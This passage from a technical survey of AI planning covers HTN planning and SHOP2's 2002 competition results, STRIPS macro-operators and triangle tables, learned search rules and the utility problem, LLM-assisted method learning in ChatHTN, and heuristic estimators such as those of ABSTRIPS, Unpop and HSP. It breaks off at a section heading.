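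In the worst case, HTN planning is harder than classical planning. Erol and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every HTN problem whether a plan exists, even when the operators and methods contain no variables. The results below also assume no variables. If every network is totally ordered, the question is decidable but EXPTIME-complete, so the hardest cases take exponential time. It is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning, if each network has at most one compound task and it comes last. With only primitive tasks, the problem is NP-complete, or solvable in polynomial time if their order is fixed. *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* shows that the difficulty also depends on where methods can lead back to the task they started from. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* proves that the general problem becomes decidable if the planner may also insert actions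 that no method calls for.

### SHOP2 in the 2002 competition

SHOP2 solved 899 of 904 problems in the 2002 International Planning Competition, more than any other entrant. Long and Fox (2011), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, give the official results, including the following:

| Planner | Hand-written search knowledge | Solved | Attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | HTN methods | 899 | 904 |
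| TLPlan | Rules for avoiding bad states | 894 | 894 |
| TALPlanner | Rules for avoiding bad states | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | None | 372 | 428 |
| MIPS | None | 331 | 508 |
| FF | None | 237 | 284 |

These figures are not a like-for-like comparison. The SHOP2, TLPlan and TALPlanner teams could study each type of problem and write search knowledge for it, whereas LPG, MIPS and FF had only the problem descriptions. The organisers also set different problems for the two groups, with 508 for the fully automated planners and 904, including larger ones, for the others. FF also attempted 76 of the larger problems and solved 70, so at least some of them did not require hand-written knowledge.

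We can learn even less from the results about HTN planning in particular. TLPlan does not break tasks down. It searches forward from the starting state and uses rules to discard bad states, yet it solved nearly as many problems as SHOP2 and was generally faster. For both planners, an expert had written down how to solve each type of problem. Long and Fox conclude that nobody can separate a planner's own contribution from that of its rules. They had also hoped to measure the effort of writing the rules, but found no useful way to do so.

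Nau and colleagues printed all the knowledge they wrote for one version of ZenoTravel, a planning domain in which aircraft carry people between cities. It consists of nine operators, thirteen methods and five rules for inferring facts. Five of the operators represent real actions: board, debark, refuel, fly slowly and fly fast. The other four do bookkeeping. Five of the methods mostly keep track of the timing of actions, and the other eight contain the travel strategy.

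If a person is already in the right city, SHOP2 does nothing. If there is an aircraft in the person's city, SHOP2 uses it, trying the one with the most passengers first. Otherwise it sends for an aircraft, trying the lowest-cost option first, but doesn't take one from a city where somebody is still waiting to leave. SHOP2 calculates cost from the fuel, the distance and the importance of time and fuel in the current problem. Like the difficulty ordering in GPS, the preference for fuller aircraft persists between runs but only affects how SHOP2 carries out a task it already has.

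Writing such knowledge is laborious and easy to get wrong. At the 2000 competition, the judges disqualified SHOP from two types of problem because its developers had made mistakes in descriptions they wrote by hand. For SHOP2, the group wrote a program that translated the competition's operators automatically, but people still had to add the knowledge that made the search efficient. Nau and colleagues report spending "a great deal of effort" on their methods for the 2002 competition. One competitor told the organisers that its results would have been significantly worse with less time to prepare.

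However, methods sometimes make a problem easier to describe. The Maryland group also designed a complicated transport problem for the competition. It was fairly easy to express with HTN methods, but writing a version with only operators for the other entrants took several months.

The people who prepared the planners could also know what a plan was for. In one set of satellite problems, the stated goals were nearly trivial, such as having each satellite point at a particular target at the end, but the organisers scored plans by how much data the satellites collected. FF met the stated goals but collected no data. SHOP2 and TLPlan produced much better plans, which Long and Fox credit to the knowledge of the people who prepared them.

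Behnke and colleagues later proposed a competition in which all HTN planners would have to use the same methods. They argued that if each planner had its own methods, the results would measure the ingenuity of the person who wrote those methods.

### Tasks and goals

A planner must carry out a task, whereas it only has to make sure that a goal is true. In an example from Erol and colleagues, buying a house achieves the goal of having one but doesn't carry out the task of building one. A round trip to New York is hard to express as a goal because the traveller ends up back at the start. A planner given only the final location as its goal would return an empty plan.

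Their formalism also allows *goal tasks*, which specify a condition to achieve. If the condition already holds, an empty plan is enough. For a compound task, an empty plan is enough only if the author provides a method that allows it. In a delivery example from Behnke and colleagues, one method for getting to a location has no subtasks and applies when the vehicle is already there.

A method also need not record what a subtask is for. The delivery method lists fetching the key and, two places later, unlocking the door, but it doesn't link the two. The unlock operator requires the key, but SHOP2 uses that requirement only to check, when it reaches the unlock task, that the robot has the key.

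If the method also included "take the bucket" just before "take the parcel", SHOP2 would include this action in every delivery through the locked door, as long as the bucket was in B, and the plan would count as correct. Regression from "parcel in C" would never add it. A missing precondition can be just as harmful. Without "door locked" in the delivery method, SHOP2 could send the robot for the key even when the door was open.

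A person can often recover the reasons afterwards by regressing the goal through the finished plan. In the delivery example, this would show that the bucket serves no purpose. But regression needs a goal to start from, and an HTN problem may not have one. Someone who makes a round trip to New York ends up back at home, so their final location can't be used to work out why they left.

The operators may not contain the reasons for a plan's actions either. Behnke and colleagues point out that an author can write methods that track a truck's location without including it in the state. The methods are then part of the problem's definition, and the operators make no sense without them. An action might appear in a plan because the methods require it at that point, even though no operator's precondition depends on it.

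Some authors add the missing information by hand. AHEAD, a US Naval Research Laboratory system described in Nau and colleagues' 2005 article, helps intelligence analysts evaluate hypotheses about terrorist threats. It represents hostile activities as HTN descriptions for SHOP2, and its author annotated them with information about their function.

Like any recipe, a method stores no values for its subtasks. But SHOP2 doesn't work out why the robot needs the key. It relies on whoever wrote the method having worked this out correctly, and on that reasoning still applying to the present case.

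### Designs that keep the reason

Tate's NONLIN does keep track of why actions are in a plan. It records each condition that an action depends on, together with the actions that could make it true. Tate calls this record the *goal structure*. In his house-building example, an entry might show that the scaffolding must be up for step 6 of the plan and that step 4 puts it up. For the delivery, the main entries would be:

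| Condition | Needed for | Made true by |
|---|---|---|
| Robot holds key | Unlocking the door | Taking the key |
| Door open | Moving to C | Unlocking the door |
| Robot holds parcel | Dropping the parcel | Taking the parcel |
| Robot in C | Dropping the parcel | Moving to C |

After taking the key, the robot has to hold it until it unlocks the door. If another part of the plan made the robot put the key down, NONLIN could place that action before the robot takes the key or after it unlocks the door. NONLIN's predecessor, NOAH, could not distinguish effects that a later action needed from side effects. When it added an action to achieve a goal, it protected all of the action's effects until the plan reached that goal, so it could fail to find a workable order for a solvable problem. The goal structure allows NONLIN to ignore effects that nothing depends on.

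Tate also distinguished types of condition by who is responsible for them. A carpet layer needs the floorboards to be in place but leaves that to somebody else, so Tate calls this an *unsupervised* condition. The carpet layer has to get the carpet to the site, so that is a *supervised* condition. NONLIN adds new steps to a plan only for supervised conditions. A *usewhen* condition must already hold for the planner to use a particular recipe.

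Tate explains the need for usewhen conditions with a recipe for clearing a block by moving whatever is on top of it. If the planner treated "something is on top of the block" as a goal to achieve, it could put another block there just to take it off again. A usewhen condition prevents this by allowing the recipe only if something is already on top of the block.

A NONLIN recipe already contains some of these links. Tate's recipe for decorating a house, for example, specifies that the painting step makes "painted" true for the step of sanding and varnishing the floors. NONLIN adds other links while it builds a plan. When a goal is already true, NONLIN marks it as a "phantom", adds no actions for it and records which steps could have made it true, so the plan still shows what it depends on. Tate also expected the goal structure to be useful for monitoring a plan during execution.

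*Hierarchical goal networks* (HGNs) use goals in place of tasks. *Hierarchical Goal Network Planning* introduced them to address problems that arise because HTN tasks don't correspond to classical planning goals. An HGN method breaks a goal into subgoals, the last of which is the original goal. For the delivery, a method for "parcel in C" might list "robot holds key", "door open" and "parcel in C", in that order.

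HGN methods can be much simpler to write than HTN methods, and there is a clear test of whether they are correct, because each has to achieve its stated goal. An HTN method for "deliver the parcel" could leave the parcel in B and still be valid under the formalism. In the experiments reported in *Hierarchical Goal Network Planning*, a planner that used HGN methods compared favourably with SHOP2.

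HGN goals have the same form as classical goals, so a planner can also adapt classical estimates of the remaining distance to a goal. Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues (2016) worked on this because, without such estimates, HTN methods often have to guide the search as well as describe the task. This places a heavy burden on whoever writes the methods and can make them brittle.

An HGN method specifies what its subgoals should lead to, but it need not include how each one helps. The example lists "robot holds key" before "door open", and the connection between them is again in the unlock operator. If the door were already open and the robot didn't hold the key, the planner would still have to achieve "robot holds key" before it could move past "door open", unless the method had a precondition that ruled out this case.

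## How planners acquire know-how and what storing it costs

SHOP2's developers put a great deal of effort into writing its methods by hand. A planner can also acquire know-how by saving what it works out while solving problems. The parcel robot would then need to discover only once that it needs the key, and could reuse the plan on later deliveries. But the planner has to check each stored recipe against new problems, and a large collection can make it slower than it was before it learned.

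### Turning a plan into a macro-operator

In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) extended STRIPS to save plans as macro-operators. A plan for one particular box and door is hardly worth saving, so STRIPS first generalises it by replacing the particular objects with variables.

A planner can't generalize a plan just by replacing every name with a variable. In the delivery plan, the unlock operator works only in room B and only with the key, so those names have to stay. Simple replacement can also make a plan too narrow. The robot starts in B and later returns to B, so the same variable would replace both mentions of B, even though the robot could start somewhere else.

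STRIPS instead gives each mention of an object in the starting conditions its own variable. It then repeats its original proofs that each action's preconditions hold. If a proof works only when two variables stand for the same thing, or when a variable stands for one particular object, STRIPS makes that substitution throughout the plan. In the delivery plan, the parcel becomes any object and A becomes any room with an open door to B. The robot can start in any room with an open door to the one where the key is. B, C and the key stay as they are.

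This procedure can generalise too far. Suppose STRIPS saves a plan for pushing two boxes to two different places, with a variable for each box. Both variables could stand for the same box, and the plan would then imply that one box ends up in two places at once. Fikes and colleagues dealt with this by adding a condition that the boxes must be different.

### Triangle tables

STRIPS stores the generalised plan in a *triangle table*, which has a row and a column for each action. An action's row lists facts that hold just before it, and the columns show which earlier action made each fact true. An extra column holds the facts that the plan needs from the starting state, and an extra row at the bottom represents the end of the plan. The table is triangular because an action can use only facts established before it.

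STRIPS marks the facts that an action needs. The marked facts for the delivery plan are below, with the original names kept for readability and the action that supplies each fact in brackets. As before, the open door between A and B is left out.

| Action | Needed from the starting state | Needed from earlier actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Move from B to A | Robot in B | |
| 2. Take the key in A | Key in A | Robot in A (1) |
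| 3. Move from A to B | | Robot in A (1) |
| 4. Unlock the door | | Robot holds key (2); robot in B (3) |
| 5. Take the parcel in B | Parcel in B | Robot in B (3) |
| 6. Move from B to C | | Robot in B (3); door open (4) |
| 7. Drop the parcel in C | | Robot holds parcel (5); robot in C (6) |
| (The goal) | | Parcel in C (7) |

Like the goal structure in Tate's NONLIN, the table records what each action is for. The robot takes the key in action 2 because action 4 needs it. The robot still holds the key at the end of the plan, but the table does not mark this fact after action 4 because nothing else depends on it.

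The table also shows whether the robot can start partway through the plan. To start at action 5, the robot needs every marked fact in that action's row and the rows below it, except those that actions 5 to 7 supply. The facts it needs are "parcel in B", "robot in B" and "door open". If all three hold, the last three actions will achieve the goal, however those facts came about. Goal regression gives the same three conditions for action 5, so a triangle table is in effect a stored regression.

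A program called PLANEX uses the table to supervise the robot. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) had already described an early version. After each action, PLANEX starts at the goal row and works back until it finds a tail of the plan that the robot can run. If the robot fails to grip the key in A, the conditions for action 3 don't hold but those for action 2 do, so the robot tries again. If somebody has already opened the door, PLANEX can go straight to action 5. If no tail fits, STRIPS makes a new plan.

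The variables let PLANEX adapt a plan to some extent while carrying it out. In one experiment, the robot was supposed to go through a second room into a third, but found a box blocking the door. PLANEX chose different values for the variables and sent the robot through a fourth room instead. In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) later proposed the format as the basis for a general robot-programming language.

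STRIPS can also use part of a stored plan. If a later goal is only to have the door open, it uses the first four actions. If the goal is to hold the parcel, it keeps action 5 and whatever action 5 depends on, which leaves moving to A, moving back to B and taking the parcel. STRIPS then checks which tail of the shortened plan it can apply. If the robot is already in B, it skips the round trip and only the last action remains.

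Fikes and colleagues tested macro-operators on five problems in a model of seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes. The first problem gave STRIPS its first macro-operator. On the other four, the results were as follows:

| Problem | Time without macro-operators | Time with them | Search nodes without | Search nodes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 min 42 s | 3 min 54 s | 33 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 min 3 s | 6 min 34 s | 22 | 14 |
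| 4 | 14 min 9 s | 4 min 37 s | 51 | 9 |
| 5 | Not solved | 9 min 13 s | | 14 |

The solution to problem 5 had eleven actions. Because Fikes and colleagues designed the sequence to show how STRIPS could reuse its plans, the savings may not be typical. Even in this sequence, the gain on problem 3 was small.

STRIPS deletes a macro-operator if a newer one contains it, so only two were left after these five problems. A separate series of eight problems ended with a single macro-operator of 19 actions. But Fikes and colleagues warned that a planner that keeps learning needs some way to forget plans, or it may accumulate more than it can handle. They suggested counting how often each plan is used and discarding the rarely used ones, though they hadn't tried this. The count would persist between runs, but it would only show how often a plan is useful.

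### Learning rules by regression

Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) returned to these ideas in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* with a planner called Moose, which learns rules from small training problems and applies them to larger ones. If a training problem has several goals, Moose handles them one at a time. It finds a shortest plan for the first goal, then plans for the next from the state it has reached. By default, it tries up to three goal orders.

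Moose then regresses each goal through its plan. After every step back, it replaces the objects with variables and saves a rule. The rule contains the conditions that must hold, the goal it serves, the remaining actions and their number. On a new problem, Moose checks the rules with the fewest actions first and runs the first one that fits the present state and a goal it has not yet achieved. It repeats this until it has achieved every goal.

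For the delivery, rule 3 would apply when the robot and parcel are in B and the door is open. Rule 7 would start with the trip to fetch the key. If the door is open, Moose reaches rule 3 first, so the robot doesn't fetch the key.

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, a blog post by one of Moose's authors that shares its title with the 1972 paper, uses "value" for the number attached to a rule, which is the distance to the goal. A regression planner works out this distance during a run and then discards it. Moose keeps it, so its rules are closer to stored subgoal values than macro-operators are. But the number belongs to a rule for a particular kind of goal. The rules for getting a parcel to C give the robot no reason to pick up a key unless the current problem includes getting something to C.

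Chen and colleagues trained Moose five times on each of eight classical planning domains and four with numerical quantities. Given half an hour per problem, Moose solved every test problem, except that two of the trained versions each failed on one logistics problem. The other planners solved over 20% fewer. Moose found better plans than LAMA, a leading general-purpose planner, in five of the classical domains and worse ones in three. In all eight, finding some plan is easy but finding the best one is hard. Chen and colleagues had also removed the route-finding from two of them.

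Moose's main weakness is that it handles goals separately. Chen and colleagues tested how often this works by solving each problem's goals one after another, in random order, across 38 domains from past planning competitions. This produced a result within the time and memory limits for 1,184 problems, but only 590 of those results were valid plans. In the others, a later step could undo an earlier goal, as happens in the Sussman anomaly.

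The order of the goals also affects how hard it is to tell whether a plan exists. If the goals can be achieved in any order and a program can find the plan for each one in polynomial time, it can also answer this question in polynomial time. If only some orders work, the problem is NP-complete, even though planning for each goal still takes only polynomial time.

### Chunking and explanation-based learning

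A planner can save rules about which option to choose during a search, instead of saving actions. Soar, a general problem-solving program that Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, does this through *chunking*. When Soar's rules don't settle what to do next, it sets up a subgoal to resolve the question, often by trying out the options in its internal model. Once it has an answer, it traces which facts about the original situation the answer depended on and stores a rule, called a *chunk*, that goes directly from those facts to the answer.

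Suppose Soar controls the parcel robot and has no rule for handling the locked door. It tries several actions in its model and finds that going to A for the key leads to a solution. The resulting chunk might be the rule "If the goal is to have an object in C, the robot is in B, the door is locked and the key is in A, then move to A." On the next delivery, Soar can apply this rule without searching.

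In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson describes Newell's view that routine activity differs from what people usually call problem solving in the amount of search involved. Someone who knows a domain well no longer has to search for the right operator. But Anderson argues that means-ends analysis can't by itself explain why people improve with practice, or why the same person solves a problem differently on different occasions. His own theory, ACT\*, therefore adds *strength*, a lasting quantity that belongs to know-how.

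PRODIGY, a planner from Carnegie Mellon, learns search rules through *explanation-based learning*. After solving a problem, it uses its knowledge of the operators to explain why a choice turned out well or badly. It then generalises the explanation into a rule for similar choices. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues report in *Explanation based learning* (1989) that PRODIGY learns from successful decisions, failures that wasted effort and goals that interfere with each other unexpectedly.

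The nine-action delivery, in which the robot has to come back for the parcel, is an example of such interference. A program can prove from the operators that this detour will happen whenever the robot goes to the destination before it takes an object that is somewhere else, so it could learn a rule to work on "robot holds parcel" before "robot in C". A single example is enough because the proof identifies the facts that caused the detour. A statistical learner would need many deliveries to find the same pattern.

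### The utility problem

A correct rule may still not be worth keeping, because the planner spends time testing the rule's conditions even when they don't hold. *Acquiring effective search control rules* says that in PRODIGY, the benefits of applying a rule must, over the long run, outweigh the time spent testing it. Otherwise the planner gets slower as it learns, which is known as the *utility problem*.

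Steven Minton, who studied the problem in PRODIGY, measured a rule's usefulness as

utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average matching cost

The average saving is the search time the rule saves when it applies. The frequency of use is how often the rule applies when the planner tests it, and the matching cost is the time each test takes.

Suppose the rule about taking the parcel first saves two seconds of search whenever it applies, and testing whether it applies takes 0.02 seconds. If the rule applies in 5% of tests, its utility is 2 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.08 seconds per test, so it saves 80 seconds over a thousand tests. If it applies in only 0.5% of tests, the rule is still correct, but its utility is 2 × 0.005 − 0.02 = −0.01 seconds per test, and the planner loses ten seconds over a thousand tests. PRODIGY estimates these quantities from training problems and can discard rules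 that take more time to test than they save.

This number persists from one run to the next, but it measures seconds of computation. A rule for fetching the key could have a very high utility because it saves a long search whenever the door is locked. The planner would therefore keep the rule, but the high utility would not make the robot fetch a key when the door was open, or prefer a state in which it held one.

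*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* separates two causes of the utility problem. A single rule may take a great deal of computation to match, or the planner may have so many rules that matching them all takes too much computation.

The first cause can make a rule slower than the search it replaces. Suppose Soar finds a route through five doors in a building where every room has four, using other knowledge to choose a promising door each time so that it looks at only a few routes. If the chunk leaves out that knowledge and records only that five doors connect the start to the destination, the matching program may have to consider every chain of five doors, of which there are 4⁵ = 1,024. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* describes a version of Soar's learning mechanism in which matching a learned rule takes no more work than the problem solving it came from.

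Even with that limit, testing a large collection of rules can take a long time. If a planner had a thousand rules that each took 0.02 seconds to test, and tested them separately, every decision would take an extra 20 seconds. Each rule might still look worthwhile on its own, but if several avoid the same unproductive search, the planner saves that time only once and still has to test them all. *COMPOSER*, which describes a learning system designed to correct deficiencies in PRODIGY's, therefore defines a rule's utility relative to the planner that will receive it. A rule that saves two seconds in a planner with no other rules may save nothing in one that already has a similar rule.

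### Learning methods for hierarchical planners

An HTN planner can also learn from solved examples. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) describes an earlier program, HTN-MAKER, that learns this way. Its inputs are records of plans, including the state after each action, and a list of *annotated tasks*, which specify what must hold before each task and what the task should achieve. The annotations are needed because an ordinary HTN task has no meaning apart from its methods.

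Suppose the annotated task "fetch the key" should achieve "robot holds key". In the record of the seven-action delivery, this becomes true after the second action. Regressing this goal through the first two actions gives the conditions "robot in B" and "key in A". The learner can then store a method that applies under these conditions and consists of moving to A and taking the key. A person might have written the same method by hand.

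Regression over the whole delivery gives slightly different conditions from those of the handwritten method. The regressed conditions require the robot and the parcel to be in B and the key to be in A, but they don't require the door to be locked, because the unlock operator has no such precondition. The plan would also work with the door open, so the robot might fetch a key it didn't need. Goal regression guarantees that a learned method will succeed, but not that every step in it will be necessary. Moose avoids this mistake by checking its shorter rules first, and PLANEX by starting from the end of the plan.

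Researchers have since extended this kind of learning to actions with uncertain results and, by combining it with reinforcement learning, to actions with different costs. Another program learns operators and methods together from records with missing facts. According to Xu and Muñoz-Avila, this works better than learning the methods before the operators.

### Asking a language model for a missing method

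Xu and Muñoz-Avila don't need to collect examples in advance. Their work builds on ChatHTN, an HTN planner that queries ChatGPT when none of its methods fits a task. ChatHTN sends the annotated task, the current state and the available operators, and ChatGPT returns a sequence of actions. ChatHTN then simulates the sequence in its own model and rejects it unless each action is possible and the result is what the task requires.

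The original ChatHTN used ChatGPT's answer once and then discarded it. Xu and Muñoz-Avila added a step that regresses the task's intended effects through the actions, replaces the specific objects with variables and saves the result as a method. In their example, a drone has to rescue Maria from a disaster area, and the planner has no method for this. ChatGPT suggests flying to Maria, picking her up, flying to the safe haven and setting her down. When the drone later has to rescue John, who is in the same place, the planner applies the learned method without querying ChatGPT again.

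They tested this with GPT-4 Turbo in two domains:

- In the logistics domain, there were three cities, each with two post offices and an airport, as well as three trucks and one aeroplane. Each problem involved moving packages in five separate tasks, and successful plans had between about 50 and 80 actions.
- In the search-and-rescue domain, one drone had to find and rescue five survivors. Successful plans had between about 20 and 50 actions.

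For each domain, they wrote a complete set of methods and generated ten random problems. They then removed one method at a time and ran every problem three times, with and without learning. With learning, the planner consistently made fewer calls to ChatGPT and solved at least as many problems, sometimes more. They deleted the learned methods after each problem, so the experiment measures reuse only within a problem, for instance from one survivor to the next. A planner that kept its methods would have more chances to reuse them but would also have to search through a growing collection.

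Learning can help the planner solve more problems because it reduces the number of calls to ChatGPT, each of which could return a wrong answer. If ChatGPT were right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, all five calls in a set of five would be right only 59% of the time. A planner that learns a method from the first correct answer can avoid the other four calls.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila report that a call takes several seconds, whereas applying a method takes a few hundred nanoseconds. If a call takes three seconds and checking a method takes 300 nanoseconds, the method has positive utility under Minton's formula as long as it applies more than once in ten million checks. The utility problem mattered more when the alternative to using a method was a fairly quick symbolic search.

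The learned methods are seriously limited, though, because each is a fixed sequence of primitive actions. The planner can't learn to repeat a subtask as often as necessary. If ChatGPT shows how to rescue everybody from a place with two survivors, the planner learns a method for exactly two and has to ask ChatGPT again when it finds three. The planner also did badly when Xu and Muñoz-Avila removed the methods for the top-level task, because ChatGPT then had to produce the entire plan at once.

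Getting a language model to write all the know-how in advance is harder still. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, using 2,270 problems from five domains in PlanBench, a collection of planning problems described in ordinary language. Their software could extract a planning model from about 36% of the language model's answers, whether or not the planning model was hierarchical. But only 1% of the hierarchical planning models were syntactically valid, compared with 20% of the others. These were preliminary experiments with a simple prompting method. ChatHTN needs much less from a language model because it already has the operators and most of the methods, and it works out the conditions of a new method itself.

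The methods that Xu and Muñoz-Avila's planner collects form a small library of skills. Each entry contains a task, the conditions for using the method and a list of actions, but no success rate or score. The planner checks that an answer works before saving it, and regression then ensures that the method will work wherever its conditions hold, provided that the operators are accurate. Success rates would be more useful in a library whose entries sometimes failed.

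### Keeping the subgoals themselves

A system can also store subgoals between runs. Hinrichs and Forbus (2013) did this in *Beyond the Rational Player* for Freeciv, a strategy game in which each player builds a civilisation over several thousand simulated years. Working everything out afresh takes a lot of computation because a player has 72 legal actions on the first turn and more than 300 after 150 turns.

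Their program starts with no subgoals. It watches a person play and records how quantities in the game affect one another. It might learn, for example, that a city's food supply rises with the food the surrounding land produces. If the goal is to maximise the city's food, producing more on the land becomes a subgoal. It also learns from instruction in ordinary language that irrigation affects how much food the land produces, so irrigation becomes a subgoal too. Working back from the goal of winning in this way, it builds a network of goals and subgoals.

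Hinrichs and Forbus found that rederiving these connections for every decision was too slow, so they had the program build the network in advance and save it with its other knowledge of the game. Looking up a connection was about 36 to 250 times faster than computing it. The saved goals refer to types of things, such as "all cities that the current player owns", so they still apply in a new game with different cities and a different player.

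When a unit needs something to do, the program searches the network from the top down and assigns the unit to the highest goal it has a method for pursuing. For a group of workers, this might be irrigation. The program treats higher goals as more important. It also records which goals conflict, for example because they compete for the same resources. The version that Hinrichs and Forbus describe as working doesn't yet use this information to balance conflicting goals.

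This comes closer to storing a subgoal's value than any macro-operator, chunk or method does. The program keeps "irrigate the land" as a goal from one game to the next, and the goal's position in the network ranks it against other goals. But irrigation has no numerical value of its own, and the network still links it to food production and, through that, to winning. If the program learns that irrigation no longer affects food, it can remove the link. If it had stored only a ranking of goals, it would have no record of which fact to check.

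## Where estimates of worth enter planning

Hinrichs and Forbus's Freeciv program ranks its goals, GPS orders differences, a modified version of STRIPS numbers its preconditions, and HTN methods come in a fixed order. Many planners also calculate the distance to the goal from every state they consider. If any of these rankings or distances made a means, such as a key, valuable in itself, it would be wrong to claim that such planners use means without valuing them.

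### Rankings that persist

STRIPS treats all preconditions alike, so it can spend a long time working out how a robot gets from room to room before it finds that the overall plan is impossible. *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) describes a modified version called ABSTRIPS, which gives each precondition a number, its *criticality*. ABSTRIPS first makes an outline plan that considers only the most critical preconditions. It then considers the next level of preconditions and inserts whatever actions they require.

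The programmer roughly ranks the types of fact by importance, and ABSTRIPS revises the ranking by examining the operators. A precondition that no operator can change gets the highest criticality, while one that a short plan can achieve counts as a detail.

Suppose that for the delivery robot, facts about objects have criticality 2, and facts about the robot's location and the door have criticality 1. At the upper level, the plan for getting the parcel to C has two actions, taking the parcel and dropping it in C. At the lower level, the robot has to be in C before the drop, so ABSTRIPS inserts the trip for the key, the return to B, the unlocking and the move to C. This produces a seven-action plan and avoids the nine-action detour, because the upper-level plan has the robot take the parcel first.

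If the parcel has to go to A instead, the criticalities stay the same, but the planner only has to insert a move to A. "Robot holds key" still has criticality 2, although it isn't a precondition of any step in the plan.

A poor ranking can slow the planner down. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* points out that the method implicitly assumes that details are independent. Unlocking the door requires the robot to be in B and to hold the key. If both preconditions counted as details, the assumption would fail, because the robot has to leave B to get the key. Planning in outline can save an exponential amount of time, but it can also take much longer than ordinary planning if the planner has to keep revising the outline.

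HTN methods contain rankings in a less obvious form. SHOP uses the first applicable method in its list, so the author's order acts as a preference. A precondition can also express a preference. In the example of the traveller going to the park, the walking method applies only up to two miles. The traveller could walk further, but the author decided it wasn't worth it, and the planner applies that decision to every trip.

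| Stored ranking | Who sets it | Does it change with the goal? | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS's ordering of differences | The programmer | No | Which difference GPS tackles first, and which new subgoals it rejects as too hard |
| ABSTRIPS criticalities | The programmer and the program | No | When the planner considers a precondition |
| Order of HTN methods | The author of the methods | No, but each list belongs to one task | Which method the planner tries first |
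| Preconditions of HTN methods | The author of the methods | No, but each method belongs to one task | Which methods the planner may use in a given state |

GPS and ABSTRIPS come closest to ranking subgoals, since an unmet precondition becomes a subgoal. However, all four rankings apply only to differences, preconditions or tasks that have already come up in the current problem. They can make a planner deal with the key before the parcel, or choose a roundabout way of fetching the key, but they can't make fetching the key a subgoal.

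### Estimates that last for one search

McDermott (1996), in *A Heuristic Estimator for Means-Ends Analysis in Planning*, presented Unpop, a program that derives all its subgoals again after every action. GPS and STRIPS build up their subgoals gradually and keep them as they search, whereas Unpop keeps only the sequence of actions it has chosen so far. In each state, it works back from the goal until it reaches actions that are possible immediately, and estimates how many actions the goal still requires. It then discards the subgoals and adds an action to the plan.

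To estimate the effort for an unmet condition, Unpop counts one action for achieving it and adds the estimated effort for that action's preconditions. If several actions could achieve the condition, it uses the one with the lowest total. For a set of conditions, it adds up the estimates for those that don't hold yet. The middle column below shows the results for the delivery problem.

| Condition | Estimate with the door locked | Estimate with the door open |
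|---|---|---|
| Robot in A | 1 | 1 |
| Robot holds key | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Door open | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |
| Robot in C | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 |
| Robot holds parcel | 1 | 1 |
| Parcel in C | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

With the door locked, the estimate is six, but the shortest plan has seven actions. The estimate leaves out the return from A to B because the robot starts in B, so "robot in B" counts as done even though the robot has to leave B to fetch the key. With the door open, the estimate of three is correct. The table includes the key for comparison, but Unpop wouldn't consider it in this case, because no unmet condition leads back to it.

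McDermott's main test was a larger problem of the same kind. A robot moves around a grid in which some intersections are locked, and each lock needs a key of the right shape. The robot can carry only one object at a time and has to take a diamond-shaped key to a particular place. The shortest plan has 43 actions, and Unpop's initial estimate was 36. McDermott counted 16 million possible situations, considering only the positions of the robot and two of the keys, and the states of their locks. Unpop found a plan within five actions of the shortest after examining about 60 partial plans. It also gave an infinite estimate for getting a third, triangular key, which the robot couldn't reach, so it didn't try to get that key.

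Each estimate was slow to compute, though. Each derivation of the subgoals took about 25 seconds on a workstation of the time, and the whole search took half an hour. As with the utility problem for learned rules, an estimate is useful only if it saves more search time than it takes to compute.

Unpop did badly when a plan had to undo part of the goal and restore it later. To service a refrigerator, a robot had to remove four screws, but the goal also required all four to be in place at the end. Every screw still in place counted as progress, so Unpop tried every way of removing two or three screws before it considered removing all four. In *Using Regression-Match Graphs to Control Search in Planning* (1999), McDermott acknowledged that the method neglects interactions between goals.

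In *Planning as heuristic search*, Bonet and Geffner (2001) derived similar estimates for their planner HSP from a simplified problem called the *delete relaxation*, in which actions add facts but never delete any. A robot that moves from B to A then counts as being in both rooms. It can deliver the parcel in six actions: move to A, take the key, unlock the door, take the parcel, move to C and drop the parcel. An optimal plan for the relaxed problem is never longer than the shortest real plan, because deletions can only make the problem harder.

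Finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, so HSP approximates its length. The estimated cost *g* of a fact *p* is 0 if *p* already holds. Otherwise it is

g(p) = min over actions that add p of [1 + sum of g(q) over the action's preconditions q]

HSP starts by assigning 0 to every fact that holds and infinity to every other fact. It then applies the formula repeatedly until no figure changes. In the delivery problem, this gives the figures in the table above.

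"Robot holds key" has a figure of 2 whether or not the door is locked. This figure measures only how hard the key is to get. The key's usefulness shows up in HSP's estimate for the goal, which drops when the robot takes the key only if the robot needs it. Suppose the robot is in A and already holds the parcel. If the door is locked, taking the key reduces the estimate for "parcel in C" from 6 to 5. If the door is open, the estimate is 3 whether or not the robot takes the key.

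The sum in HSP's formula treats the preconditions as independent, so it can count the same work twice. With two parcels to deliver from B to C, HSP would count fetching the key and unlocking the door once for each parcel, giving an estimate of 12 when nine actions are enough. Using the highest estimate for any precondition instead of the sum never overestimates, but Bonet and Geffner found that it often gives less guidance. It would give 5 for either one parcel or two. FF, one of the planners in the 2002 competition, constructs a plan for the relaxed problem and counts its actions, so it can count fetching the key and unlocking the door only once. A relaxed plan for two parcels needs eight actions.

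HSP entered a planning competition in 1998 against three planners that used quite different methods. It solved 82 of the 140 problems in the first round, while none of the others solved more than 64. It was slower than two of them on average, and often returned longer plans. During a run, HSP keeps a table of the states it has generated so that it doesn't have to recompute their estimates. These are estimated distances to the current goal, so they no longer apply once the goal changes.

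### Regression as value computation

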